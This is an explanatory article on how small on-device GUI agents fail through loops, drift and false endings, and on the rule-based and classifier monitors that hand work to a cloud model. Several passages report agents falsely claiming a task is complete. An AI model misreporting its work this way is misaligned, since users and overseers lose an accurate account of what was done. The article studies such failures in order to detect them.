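# How small on-device AI agents are monitored for failure and when they hand over to a cloud model

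## Why small agents fail partway through a task, and what escalation means

A language-model agent carries out a task by repeatedly observing a state, choosing an action and seeing the result. A GUI agent does this through a graphical interface, by tapping, typing, scrolling and clicking. The most capable agents run on large models in data centres. Smaller ones can run on a phone or laptop, which is cheap and keeps the contents of the screen on the device, but they fail much more often, sometimes in the middle of a task that started well.

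Several systems from 2025 and 2026 therefore combine a small local model, called the device model, with a stronger remote one, called the cloud model. The device model does the work by default, while a monitor checks whether the task is failing. The monitor may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or another language model. If the monitor flags a failure, the system escalates, which means it passes either one step or the rest of the task to the cloud model.

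### A task from instruction to final screen

*OpenPhone* (Jiang and Huang, 2025) describes a phone agent with eight actions: tap, type, swipe, long press, back, home, wait and finish. If a user says "Turn on my 7:30 alarm", the agent might carry out the task as follows.

1. The agent sees the home screen and taps the Clock icon.
2. The Clock app opens on the stopwatch, where the user left it. The agent taps the Alarm tab.
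3. A list of alarms appears, with the 7:30 alarm off. The agent taps its switch.
4. The list now shows the 7:30 alarm on. The agent finishes and reports that the alarm is set.

Each line is one step, a round of observation and action, and the four lines together make up the trajectory. Dong and Jiang (2026), in *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, write a single step as

aₜ = π(q, sₜ, hₜ)

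where q is the user's instruction, sₜ the current screen, hₜ the history of the task so far, π the model and aₜ the action it chooses. The instruction stays the same throughout, while the screen and the history change after every action.

Dong and Jiang give the example of an alarm screen much like the one in step 3. The model has four options: add an alarm, tap the disabled 7:30 alarm, press Back, or declare the task complete. The phone would carry out any of them and wouldn't show an error message if the choice was wrong. The agent also decides when the task is over, so it can stop with the alarm still off.

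### Why the model has to be small

The first limit on a small on-device agent is memory. An ordinary language model needs all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, in working memory at once. In 2026, Apple introduced its third generation of foundation models, including a standard on-device model with 3 billion parameters. A larger one has 20 billion, but it is kept in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Apple still uses its most capable cloud model for agentic tool use.

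Speed is the next constraint, and it depends mostly on how much the model writes. On a phone's neural processing unit, a chip built for neural-network arithmetic, Dong and Jiang measured a 4-billion-parameter model reading 1,473 tokens (word fragments) per second but writing only 17.9. An agent that reasons in words before each tap produces all of that reasoning at the slower rate. *PastForward* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) timed a 2-billion-parameter model on a Galaxy S26 Ultra. Each step took 8.57 seconds of computation, including 5.95 for writing, plus another 2.5 seconds for the app to respond. At that pace, a 20-step task takes almost four minutes. A bigger model would be slower still, since *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the time per written token grows roughly in line with the parameter count.

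Running a model on a phone also produces heat and drains the battery. In Zou and colleagues' text-polishing test, running the model on the phone drew more than 1.38 times the power of sending the work to the cloud. They also say the back of a phone should stay below 42°C. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026), an iPhone 16 Pro wrote 20 long replies in a row with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. As the phone warmed up, its speed fell from about 40 tokens per second to under 24, mostly during the first few replies. The whole run used 5% of the battery. For an occasional task, heat and waiting time look like tighter limits than the battery.

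Small agents complete fewer tasks than large ones. Jiang and Huang tested agents on AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 tasks in nine Android apps. Their 3-billion-parameter model completed 3 tasks before they trained it for phone use and 21 (15.2%) afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large cloud model of the time, completed 56.5%.

### How errors accumulate

Part of that gap comes from the length of the tasks. If a task needs N steps, and each is correct with probability p regardless of the others, the chance of getting them all right is pᴺ. With p = 0.95, a 5-step task succeeds 77% of the time and a 20-step task only 36%. Raising p to 0.99 lifts the 20-step figure to 82%, and reaching 90% takes a per-step accuracy of about 99.5%. A gain of a few points that might look unimportant in a test of single screens can therefore greatly increase the share of long tasks that succeed.

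Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the formula is only a baseline. Agents can recover from mistakes. An agent that taps the wrong tab can press Back and continue the task, having lost only a few seconds. Errors also depend on one another. A wrong tap leaves the agent on the wrong screen, perhaps with a false note in its history, and the agent then chooses its next action based on both.

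*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence in 2,518 agent trajectories, most of them with every step marked correct or incorrect. In computer-use tasks, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. Agents still completed the task in 30.5% of all runs that included a mistake. The agents were mostly large models working in terminals and on code, so these figures may not carry over to a 3-billion-parameter model on a phone. Some of the effect may also come from hard tasks, which can produce several errors in a row even when one doesn't cause the next.

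Even so, the pattern matters for escalation. If each step's chance of success depends only on whether the previous step was correct, the two computer-use rates imply that about 89% of steps are correct in the long run. If steps were independent, that accuracy would produce an error-free 20-step run 9% of the time. Here it produces one about 34% of the time because errors cluster, and the remaining runs contain long stretches of errors. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar observation about GUI tasks: many steps are routine, and failures are concentrated in a few risky moments. If that is right, a strong model could rescue many tasks while doing only some of the work.

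Wang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to illustrate how much such a rescue helps. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure over 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a monitor can help by shortening the time a run spends contaminated, without changing the device model's accuracy.

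### Loops, drift and poor actions

A loop is a repeated action or cycle of actions that brings the task no closer to completion. Wei and colleagues give an example from a spreadsheet task. The agent wrote that it had repeatedly clicked cell A4 without success and needed a different approach, but it then kept switching between A4 and A5 for several more steps without entering anything. Loops help explain why failed runs are long. For one 8-billion-parameter model in their study, failed runs took 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones.

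In drift, each action looks sensible on its own but no longer serves the user's goal. In the alarm task, the agent might open the Bedtime tab, find a wake-up time of 7:30 there, switch on that schedule and finish, leaving the alarm off. Wei and colleagues found that a sizeable share of failed runs ended when the model marked the task as done, which is consistent with drift.

Action quality means how likely a single proposed action is to be correct. For example, if an alarm is meant to be on and already is, tapping its switch is a low-quality action because it turns the alarm off. Dong and Jiang try to prevent this kind of mistake by telling the model each switch's current position and what a tap would do. A monitor can judge a poor action before the phone executes it, but a loop only becomes visible over several steps. The categories overlap because one bad tap often starts a loop or a drift.

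### From one choice per question to many choices per task

Before these agents, FrugalGPT (2023), Hybrid LLM (2024) and RouteLLM (2024) aimed to use expensive models less often when answering single questions. Wei and colleagues divide this earlier work into routing, which picks one model for each question, and cascading, which moves up to a stronger model only when needed, based on an estimate of answer quality or a rule for when to stop.

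*Large Language Models over Networks* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical router works. Its developers first measure the quality, speed and cost of each candidate model on sample questions. They then train a small classifier to predict which model offers the best trade-off for a new question within a budget. The classifier treats each question independently, which is reasonable when the question is complete at the start and nothing follows the answer.

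An agent's task is different, because the instruction gives little indication of the screens to come. The Clock app may open on the alarm list, on the stopwatch, or behind a request for permission to send notifications. In Park and colleagues' measurements, when an agent repeated an action on a screen it had met in an earlier task, the same next screen followed in only 52 to 59% of cases. Difficulty can therefore change with any new screen. A router that chooses a model only before the first step can't switch to the cloud model if the device model gets stuck at step 9, and if it chose the cloud model at the start, the user pays for a large model even on easy steps such as opening the Clock app.

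Cascading is also difficult because there is no finished answer to grade partway through a task. A step can look fine but send the task in the wrong direction, and the damage may appear only several steps later. Checking every step with the cloud model would catch more of these errors, but Wei and colleagues note that it would use up much of the saving.

Choosing between the device and cloud models before a task starts is still useful in some cases. Jiang and Huang's system keeps a list of apps in which the device model almost never succeeds, including a personal-finance app with a success rate of 0%, and may send complex tasks in those apps straight to the cloud. Waiting for signs of trouble gains nothing when the device model struggles with the app as a whole. For the remaining tasks, the system has to keep deciding whether to escalate while the task runs.

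### Four separate decisions

"When to escalate" involves at least four decisions, and a system can get one right and another wrong.

A trigger is the condition that makes the system run a check or escalate. It can occur at every step, at a fixed interval or after some event in the task. Jiang and Huang's system sets a starting step and an interval before the task begins. If it starts at step 3 and checks every 4 steps, it looks at steps 3, 7 and 11. A loop that begins at step 4 can't be caught until step 7, however good the monitor is. Wei and colleagues instead run small classifiers after every step, which is practical because the classifiers read only text.

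A monitor needs different inputs to detect different kinds of failure. A fixed rule or a classifier can often detect a loop from the agent's recent actions alone. Detecting drift also requires the user's instruction, because the same taps may be right for one goal and wrong for another. A monitor built only to detect loops will therefore miss drift. Wei and colleagues give the user's task to the classifier that looks for completed stages of the work, but not to the one that looks for stalls.

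The cloud model may choose the next action, finish the task, or only inspect the progress so far. Inspection alone is not escalation, because the device model stays in charge. A cloud model that does take over needs a handoff context, which is the information about the task that it receives at that point. Wei and colleagues rewrite the device model's recent history into the cloud model's format so that the cloud model can continue from the current screen. A fuller handoff is not necessarily better, because the history may contain the misunderstanding that caused the trouble.

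These two systems differ most plainly in whether the device model gets control back. Jiang and Huang's system switches to the cloud model at most once, then stops monitoring and lets the cloud model finish. This rules out a second failure by the device model, but any easy steps that remain also run in the cloud. In Wei and colleagues' system, the device model can resume once the signs of a stall have passed. That saves cloud calls when the hard part was short, but the device model may get stuck again on the next screen. Frequent switching also adds work because the new model must receive and process the history each time, and Yuan and colleagues point out that this work grows as the session gets longer.

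## Detecting loops and drift with fixed rules

The monitor that uses the least compute is a fixed rule that compares the agent's newest action with its recent ones. It needs no training and no language model, so a phone can run it at every step without slowing the agent. Such rules detect simple loops well. They detect drift only when it shows in the order or repetition of actions, and they sometimes flag normal repetition as failure.

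### The simplest detector

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes a detector that computes a hash of each action and its arguments. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Identical data always gives the same code, and almost any change gives a different one. The detector stores the hashes from the last W steps and raises an alarm when a new action's hash matches one of them.

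Take W = 4 and three short traces from a phone:

1. An agent looking for an alarm taps the Bedtime tab, presses Back, taps the Bedtime tab again and presses Back again. The third action matches the first, so the detector correctly raises an alarm at step 3.
2. An agent looking for a name scrolls down a long contact list four times. The detector raises an alarm at step 2, even though each scroll reveals new names.
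3. An agent taps a greyed-out Save button at pixel (512, 344), then at (515, 341), then at (509, 347). Nothing happens on the screen, but the three hashes differ, so there is no alarm.

The window size also matters. With W = 4, a cycle of six different actions never raises an alarm, because each action recurs only after six steps. A longer window would catch the cycle but cause more false alarms, for instance when the agent presses the same Search button at two different points in a task.

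### Comparing the screen as well

Hashing the screen together with the action removes the false alarm in the second trace. Each scroll down the list starts from a different screen, so no pair repeats. At the bottom, the screen stops changing, and the second scroll there correctly raises an alarm. The tap-and-Back loop still raises an alarm at step 3, because the agent taps the Bedtime tab from the same screen both times. A rule that only checked whether the last action changed the screen would miss that loop, because the tap and the Back press both change it.

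*DeLoop* (2026) similarly defines a loop as a repeated call with identical arguments that returns the same observation, so the step adds no information. In its example, an agent searches a grid for unvisited servers, fails to mark the one it finds, and gets the same coordinates on the next two searches. This test needs the result of the action, so it can only flag a loop after the repeated step. The system in *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the state before the action instead, so it can stop a repeated action before the agent executes it.

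The designer still has to decide what counts as the same screen. Yu, Ma and colleagues use fields such as location, inventory and the available actions, and leave out the history and step number, which change even in a loop. On a phone, the clock in the status bar or a moving advert would make two otherwise identical screens look different. But a comparison that ignores too much can miss real progress, such as a quantity going from 2 to 3 when the agent taps a plus button.

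Detecting the loop in the third trace requires a looser comparison of the actions themselves. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) presents a loop detector that tolerates small differences in coordinates, built for small agents that operate a desktop computer. If a detector divides the screen into squares 20 pixels wide, for example, all three taps on the Save button fall into the same square and count as the same action. Larger squares would catch more loops in which the coordinates vary, but would also count taps on neighbouring buttons as the same action.

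| Trace | Action only | Action and screen | Action and screen, with nearby taps merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap, Back, tap, Back | Alarm at step 3 | Alarm at step 3 | Alarm at step 3 |
| Four scrolls down a long list | False alarm at step 2 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Three taps on a dead button | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm at step 2 |

Even the last version can flag an agent that isn't stuck, such as one that waits twice for a slow page or taps again because the first tap didn't register. Yu, Ma and colleagues therefore allow the same action on the same screen twice and step in at the third attempt.

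Changes in wording can also hide a loop, for example when an agent sends the same search in slightly different words. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) detects such loops by first looking for a repeating structure in the sequence of calls and then checking whether their contents are similar in meaning.

### Matching whole cycles

Some rules count only identical actions in a row. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) flag three consecutive identical tool calls. This rule is enough to catch one of their agents, which correctly calculated an average profit and then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns. It would miss the tap-and-Back loop because no two consecutive actions in that loop are the same.

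Lee and Choi's detector checks whether the recent actions, including the newly proposed one, end in a repeated pattern of two to four actions. It finds the two-action pattern in the tap-and-Back loop at step 4, one step later than simple hashing, but requiring the whole pattern to repeat avoids some false alarms. For example, an agent that opens one email, presses Back, opens a second email and presses Back has repeated only the Back press. Lee and Choi acknowledge that their detector may miss longer or irregular cycles.

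The detector can still mistake normal scrolling for a loop, because it treats all scrolls as the same action and doesn't compare screens. When the rule fires, the device model uses the current screenshot and recent steps to check whether the agent is stuck. In tests with a 30-billion-parameter model on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, loop recovery started on 26.6% of steps and kept the original action in 42.9% of those cases. Some of those cases were probably false alarms, but the system also keeps the original action when it finds no usable alternative.

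### LivePlan: rules for a coding agent

Cycle rules can detect when an agent repeats itself, but not when it skips an important step. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) try to detect both with LivePlan, a system described in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*. They add it to SWE-agent, an open-source agent that fixes reported bugs in software projects. SWE-agent's prescribed plan is to find the bug, reproduce it, edit the code and test the result.

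LivePlan turns the trajectory into two simpler records. One is a graph, in which each distinct action or thought is a node and arrows show the order in which they occurred. The other is a sequence of phases, such as "navigation, navigation, patching, validation". After the agent proposes a step, but before executing it, LivePlan adds the step provisionally to both records and looks for four kinds of signal:

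- An arrow back to an earlier node means that the agent is repeating an action.
- Repeated cycles in the graph mean that its actions or its reasoning are oscillating.
- More than seven consecutive steps in one phase count as stagnation.
- A missing phase counts as a plan violation, for example when the agent submits a fix without testing it.

These signals cover ten problems. For oscillation and plan violations, LivePlan blocks the proposed step and gives the agent advice, up to five times in a row. For a single repeated action or a long phase, it lets the step go ahead and adds advice afterwards, because a difficult bug may require a lot of reading. The advice is either a standard message or, at most once every five steps, a recommendation from a stronger language model.

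The seven-step limit is a good reason for that caution. In unaided runs, the longest stretch in a single phase averaged 5.64 steps when the agent solved the issue and 7.61 when it failed. These averages are close enough that some successful runs probably cross the limit.

LivePlan raised success rates on the Python issues in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs, from 21.8% to 34.1% for DeepSeek-V3, from 13.2% to 28.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 52.5% to 58.0% for MiniMax-M2.5. It added an average cost of $0.08 per issue across this benchmark and the easier SWE-bench Verified. The rules themselves took only a few milliseconds.

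Liu and colleagues also measured the gains on only those issues where two unaided runs had the same outcome. The gains shrank to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 percentage points. Part of the original gains may have been due to luck, but this selection also removes borderline issues, where advice might help most.

The alarms were far from selective. With MiniMax-M2.5, LivePlan called the stronger model in 83.3% of runs, although the unaided agent could solve 52.5% of the issues. LivePlan therefore called the stronger model on at least 35.8% of the issues even though the agent had solved them alone. Such a call can still be useful, since the agent may have been working inefficiently, but it is a poor predictor of failure.

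### The case against a language model as judge

A language model that reads the trajectory to decide whether the agent is in trouble can miss real problems, and its verdicts can vary between runs, which adds unpredictability to an already unpredictable agent. Liu and colleagues argue that a model asked both to diagnose and to advise is biased toward finding a problem even when there is none.

Reviews at fixed intervals can also come too late. In one run, a model reviewed the agent every five steps. At step 10, the agent was looking at the exact location of the bug, but the reviewer concluded that the agent hadn't found it and told it to keep exploring. The reviewer suggested a fix after step 15, but the agent had already decided to stop.

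To test the argument, Liu and colleagues replaced LivePlan's rules with a review by the stronger model every five steps. Across the three agents on SWE-bench Pro, the regular reviews turned 99 of the unaided agents' failures into successes, slightly more than LivePlan's 92. However, they also turned 44 successes into failures, compared with 11 for LivePlan. The rules therefore did better because they spoiled fewer runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

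When the system used the rules with standard messages and no stronger model, success rates rose by only 1.7 to 5.8 points, less than with the regular reviews. Much of LivePlan's gain came from the specific advice that followed an alarm.

Fixed rules are predictable, but they don't check whether an agent's actions serve the goal. An agent can find the wrong file, edit it and run an irrelevant test while still following the plan in the right order. On a phone, an agent that turns on the bedtime schedule instead of the alarm may never repeat an action, so rules for repetition would miss the mistake. Phone tasks also lack a standard sequence of phases, so LivePlan's rules for repetition are easier to reuse there than its rules for skipped stages.

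### AgentTether: comparing actions with the goal

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, give their monitor some access to meaning. Their system repairs failed runs by customer-service agents, which use tools to change orders, bookings and bank accounts. After a failure, it diagnoses what went wrong and gives the agent guidance for another attempt. During that attempt, it runs three main checks:

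- A loop check looks for repeated calls to the same tool with identical arguments.
- An expectation check asks whether the agent has taken the corrective actions in the guidance, and warns about destructive operations that the guidance doesn't call for.
- An intent check turns the goal and the current action into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how far apart they are.

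The intent check raises a possible alarm at a distance of 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.50 for most others and 0.55 for actions that only gather information. A language model must confirm the high-risk cases. To avoid reacting to one unusual step, AgentTether also smooths the distances over time after tool calls. In the usual form of such smoothing, with its setting of α = 0.3, the score is

mₜ = 0.3dₜ + 0.7mₜ₋₁

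where dₜ is the newest distance and mₜ₋₁ the previous score. Suppose the score is 0.20 and the agent takes a step with a distance of 0.80. The score rises to 0.38, which is enough to flag a destructive action but not an ordinary one. A second such step raises it to about 0.51, above the ordinary threshold, and a third to 0.59, above all three.

Zhao and colleagues tested AgentTether on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail, airline and banking tasks. Qwen3.7-max initially failed 123 of 261 tasks. With up to three more attempts, it solved 43.1% of the failed tasks without help and 60.2% with the diagnosis alone. When AgentTether also monitored the new attempts, the model solved 69.1%.

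Most of that gain came from banking, where monitoring rescued 13 tasks and spoiled 3 that the diagnosis alone would have repaired. In the airline tasks, it rescued 2 and spoiled 2. The spoiled banking tasks received an average of 29.3 interventions, compared with 11.3 for the rescued ones. Repeated warnings about actions that change an account seem to have made the agent change its plan when it should have carried out the correct operation.

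The experiment monitored only tasks that had already failed once and for which a diagnosis of the failure was available, so it doesn't show how often the same checks would disturb a first attempt that was going well. A phone agent would usually have no earlier failure to learn from, so the expectation check would have little to compare against. AgentTether also checks tool calls after they have run, so its stricter threshold for destructive actions can influence what the agent does next but can't prevent the action that triggered it.

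### From advice to escalation

LivePlan and AgentTether leave the original agent in charge, but their rules could also trigger a switch to a cloud model. Some evidence suggests that small models need this switch. When Lee and Choi gave their 30-billion-parameter agent written advice after detecting a loop, it repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time. Overall, 92.8% of these recovery attempts failed. Liu and colleagues report that in nearly all the cases where LivePlan turned a success into a failure, the advice was correct but the agent couldn't follow it. Agents can also stop following advice over time. In Zhao and colleagues' runs with guidance but no monitoring, only 71% still complied with the guidance by the fifth tool call.

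Yu, Ma and colleagues tested a direct handover in a system called LoopRoute. Jev, a fast model that chooses from a list of allowed actions without writing out its reasoning, plays the role of the device model. When Jev proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same state, a stronger model takes over for two steps and then returns control. Averaged over seven stronger models, success rose from 77.6% to 98.6% on household tasks, from 39.0% to 99.1% on map navigation, and from 54.0% to 84.1% on cooking games.

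The improvement depended on more than breaking the loop. On the map tasks, replacing each repeated action with Jev's next choice almost eliminated repetition, but success reached only 62%. The timing of calls to the stronger model also mattered. In a separate comparison on the map tasks, LoopRoute solved 99%, while calling the same model at random for about as many steps solved 74%. The cloud share in that comparison was about 20% on the map tasks and 3% on the household tasks.

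On 60 other tasks, Yu, Ma and colleagues tested how many earlier repetitions to allow before escalating. Escalating after one or two gave 53 successes either way, but escalating after one took 1,006 requests to the stronger model, compared with 833 after two. Waiting for three reduced the successes to 47 and took 975 requests, more than waiting for two.

These results come from text games with clear states and fixed lists of actions, which make repetition much easier to recognise than on a phone screen. Working alone on the map tasks, Jev solved all 36 in which it didn't repeat itself and only 3 of the 64 in which it did. LivePlan's broader set of signals appeared in most runs, including many that would have succeeded. A narrow rule based on repetition seems better suited to escalation, where each false alarm causes an unnecessary cloud call and may send the contents of the screen off the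 device. Broader rules could first trigger a cheaper local check, as in Lee and Choi's system. Wei and colleagues use a small trained classifier instead of a rule.

A loop detector also can't help when the first mistake can't be undone. GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 cooking games when it chose every action, but only 83 when LoopRoute called it after detecting a loop. In the other 17, Jev had already done something irreversible, such as ruining an ingredient. On a phone, sending a message or deleting a file would create the same problem. AgentTether's stricter treatment of risky actions is useful here, but the check has to happen before the action.

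### Why retries and cloud calls need a hard cap

Any monitor can miss a loop, so an agent also needs a limit that applies whatever the monitor decides. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 agent projects for missing limits. Their tool checks source code, without running it, for cycles that could keep calling models or tools indefinitely. It reported 74 possible cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

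Unlimited retries were the most common pattern, with 17 cases. One program requests a plan from a model and repeats the request until it can parse the answer. If the model keeps returning malformed text, the requests never stop. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA handles an empty reply by adding a correction to the conversation and calling the model again, so each retry sends more text than the last. In 65 of the 68 cases, the loop could cause uncontrolled costs for model calls.

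Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed case, but that is probably an undercount. The tool detects only loops visible in the structure of the code, and Hou and colleagues found seven it had missed. They also found that a limit can be in the wrong place. A cap on the number of turns inside one agent call doesn't help if an outer loop can keep repeating that call.

Escalation can create this kind of outer loop. The device model gets stuck, the cloud model takes two steps, the device model returns to the same screen, and the detector calls the cloud again. LoopRoute limits each takeover to two steps but doesn't limit the number of takeovers, so the only overall limit in its experiments was 100 actions per task. On a phone, the agent should also have a separate cap on cloud calls per task, including retries after a network error or an unreadable reply. When it reaches that cap, it should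 stop and ask the user what to do.

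## How a computer-use agent escalates when stuck or at milestones

A fixed rule can catch an agent that repeats itself, but an agent can also get stuck while varying its actions, or work steadily towards the wrong result. In April 2026, Wei and colleagues presented a system that uses two small trained classifiers instead of rules. One looks for signs that the agent is stuck and brings in the cloud model. The other looks for milestones, or completed stages of the task, and has a stronger model check the work at each one. Wei and colleagues released the code as StepWise.

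### Long failures and false endings

Small agents spend most of their time on runs that fail. Wei and colleagues tested two small models on OSWorld, which Epoch AI describes as 361 computer tasks in a virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux. Failed runs were 2.8 times as long as successful ones for EvoCUA-8B, which is trained for computer use, and 2.5 times as long for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that reads text and images. EvoCUA-8B completed 43.3% of the tasks and averaged 30.9 steps. If the 2.8 ratio held for those runs, a successful run took about 15 steps and a failed one about 43, so almost four-fifths of all steps went into failures. Late steps can also last three times as long as those at the start of a task, according to *OSWorld-Gold*, a study of how long computer-use agents take.

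Failed runs also contained more repeated actions, and many ended with a false claim of success. Better agents make such claims too. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that fully solved 290 of the 361 OSWorld tasks. Of its 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, and the agent never reported that it had failed. Only 44.9% of completion claims by the much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B were correct. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports the same problem outside desktop software, on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, it attributes 75.8% of failures to false success.

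When Lee and Choi gave small agents more steps or a longer history, fewer ran out of steps, but many then stopped too early instead of succeeding. A monitor that only breaks loops could likewise replace them with false endings.

### The stuck monitor

At each step, the device model writes a short explanation of its next move, called a rationale, and then an action. StepWise uses this text as follows:

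1. After the step, the stuck monitor reads the rationale and action, along with those of up to five earlier steps.
2. It produces a score for how likely it is that the agent is stuck.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the cloud model chooses the next action. Otherwise, the device model continues.

In symbols, the cloud model acts at step t + 1 if

S(wₜ) ≥ θ

where wₜ is the window of recent text, S the classifier and θ the threshold. The classifier is a version of ModernBERT, a 149-million-parameter language model that reads text but doesn't write any. It doesn't process screenshots.

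The spreadsheet loop between cells A4 and A5 shows what information the monitor has. At step 44, the agent tries to select A4 to type 2017. In each of the next five steps, it writes that it has been clicking A4 repeatedly without success. At step 49, the monitor's window consists of these six steps, including all five reports of failure.

A rule that compares actions could also catch the repeated clicks on A5. It would be less likely to catch another of Wei and colleagues' examples, in which an agent on a shopping page tries to close a drop-down menu by pressing Escape and then by clicking elsewhere. The actions differ, but the text shows that the agent is still dealing with the same menu.

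An agent's remarks about being stuck are useful evidence of failure, but they don't prove it. Kumar and colleagues searched agents' rationales for expressions such as "not working" and "going in circles". They found them in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, partly because failed runs were longer. False reports of success are harder to catch. If the agent writes that it has entered 2017 when the cell is still empty, a monitor that reads only text has no evidence that the entry failed.

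The monitor keeps scoring after the cloud model takes over, and the device model gets control back when the score falls below the threshold. That may take several steps, because after the cloud model's first action, five of the six steps in the window still come from the loop. Wei and colleagues also mention a limit on recovery and a delay that prevents rapid switching between models. They give no values for these or for the thresholds, which a developer would set by weighing success against cost.

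### The milestone monitor

The milestone monitor is a second ModernBERT classifier that reads the same six steps and the user's instruction. In one example, the user asks for the text to be aligned right on slide 3, centred on slide 4 and aligned left on slide 5. Reaching the "Right" option for slide 3 counts as a milestone. The monitor needs the instruction to recognise this, because the same click on slide 5 would be a mistake.

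When the monitor flags a milestone, a stronger model receives the instruction, the rationales and actions since the last verified milestone, and two screenshots, one from that milestone and one of the current screen. The stronger model works out what stage the agent was trying to complete and judges whether the new screenshot shows that the agent succeeded. If so, the device model continues, and the new screenshot becomes the "before" image for the next check. If not, the cloud model takes over.

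Checking at milestones can catch drift that the stuck monitor would miss. An agent that turns on the bedtime schedule instead of the 7:30 alarm repeats no actions and has no obstacle to report. If the milestone monitor flags that step, the stronger model can compare the screen with the instruction and reject the result.

The check may miss some errors, though, because the stronger model infers the intended milestone partly from the agent's actions. It could infer that the milestone was to turn on the schedule, and pass the agent because the schedule is on. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by turning the instruction into a list of visible success criteria. The agent can finish only when the screen meets every criterion and a separate model agrees. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, OSWorld success was 71.67% with this mechanism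 and 68.81% without it. Removing the loop breaker made almost no difference, at 71.63%.

The judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it is given. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a language model that looked for problems in a single screenshot did no better than chance. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that judges often treat an agent's confident closing message as evidence of success. StepWise instructs the stronger model to rely mainly on the two screenshots and use the agent's account only as support.

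### Checking the word "done"

StepWise has no separate rule for when an agent declares success. It checks a final step only if the milestone monitor flags it, so an agent that drifts and then quickly declares the task done can go unchecked.

Lee and Choi tested a check that needs no cloud model. When the device model proposes to stop, the system asks it for four more possible actions from the same screen. The task ends only if all four are also "done". With this check, OpenCUA-7B, a small agent that often stops too early, improved from 27.2% to 31.1% on OSWorld with a limit of 50 steps.

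The check can't help a model that is consistently wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B's extra samples all agreed with its decision to stop in 88.2% of cases, so Lee and Choi didn't use the check for that model. Sending the agent back with a written explanation often fails too. Their 30-billion-parameter agent declared the task done again 73.4% of the time after such a rejection. This supports StepWise's choice to hand the task to the cloud model after a failed check.

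### What the monitors learned from

To train both classifiers, Wei and colleagues collected 300 trajectories from a small agent working on randomly generated tasks. GPT-5.2 reviewed each trajectory five times and marked the steps where the agent was stuck or had reached a milestone. A step became a positive example if at least three reviews marked it, and a negative example if none did. They discarded steps marked by only one or two reviews. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%.

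These labels record how GPT-5.2 rated a step, not whether the run eventually failed. Removing the disputed steps makes the test easier than real use, where the monitor has to score every step. Wei and colleagues also used the test data to choose the best version of each classifier, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new data.

Another possible problem is overlap between training and test data. Steps from the same trajectory share much of their text, so a classifier can score well by recognising the trajectory. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) found in *LEASH* that a different monitor appeared almost perfect when steps from the same task were in both the training and test data. Wei and colleagues don't report whether they kept all steps from each trajectory in the same set.

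### What precision and recall mean here

Precision is the share of the monitor's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it flags. F1 combines the two into one number that is high only if both are high.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 91.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Milestone | 59.4% | 64.9% | 62.0% | 94.1% |

Accuracy is a misleading measure of milestone detection because milestones are rare. The figures imply that only about 7% of the test steps were milestones, so a monitor that never flagged anything would be about 93% accurate. The F1 score of 62.0% is more informative. Identifying milestones is also partly a matter of judgement, since the F1 was only 77.1% when Wei and colleagues compared separate GPT-5.2 reviews with each other.

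For every 100 true milestones, the monitor detects about 65 and mistakenly flags about 44 other steps. A false milestone sends two screenshots off the device and usually leads to one call to the stronger model, after which the device model continues. Occasionally, the stronger model may classify an unfinished stage as a failure and trigger an unnecessary takeover.

A missed milestone can do more damage, because an agent that has drifted continues without a check. With a milestone about every 14 steps, one miss could let the drift continue for another 14 steps. The next check covers everything since the last verified milestone, so it may still reveal the mistake, but by then the agent may have sent a message or overwritten a file. If the monitor misses the last milestone, the task can end unchecked. It therefore makes sense to set the milestone threshold low and accept some false flags.

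The stuck monitor's high precision depends on how often the agent gets stuck. The reported figures imply that the agent was stuck in about 36% of the test steps and that the monitor wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If a better agent were stuck in only 5% of its steps and the error rates stayed the same, about half of the alarms would be false. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 healthy steps, about 64% of runs would have at least one if the errors were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because neighbouring windows share most of their text and errors are likely to cluster.

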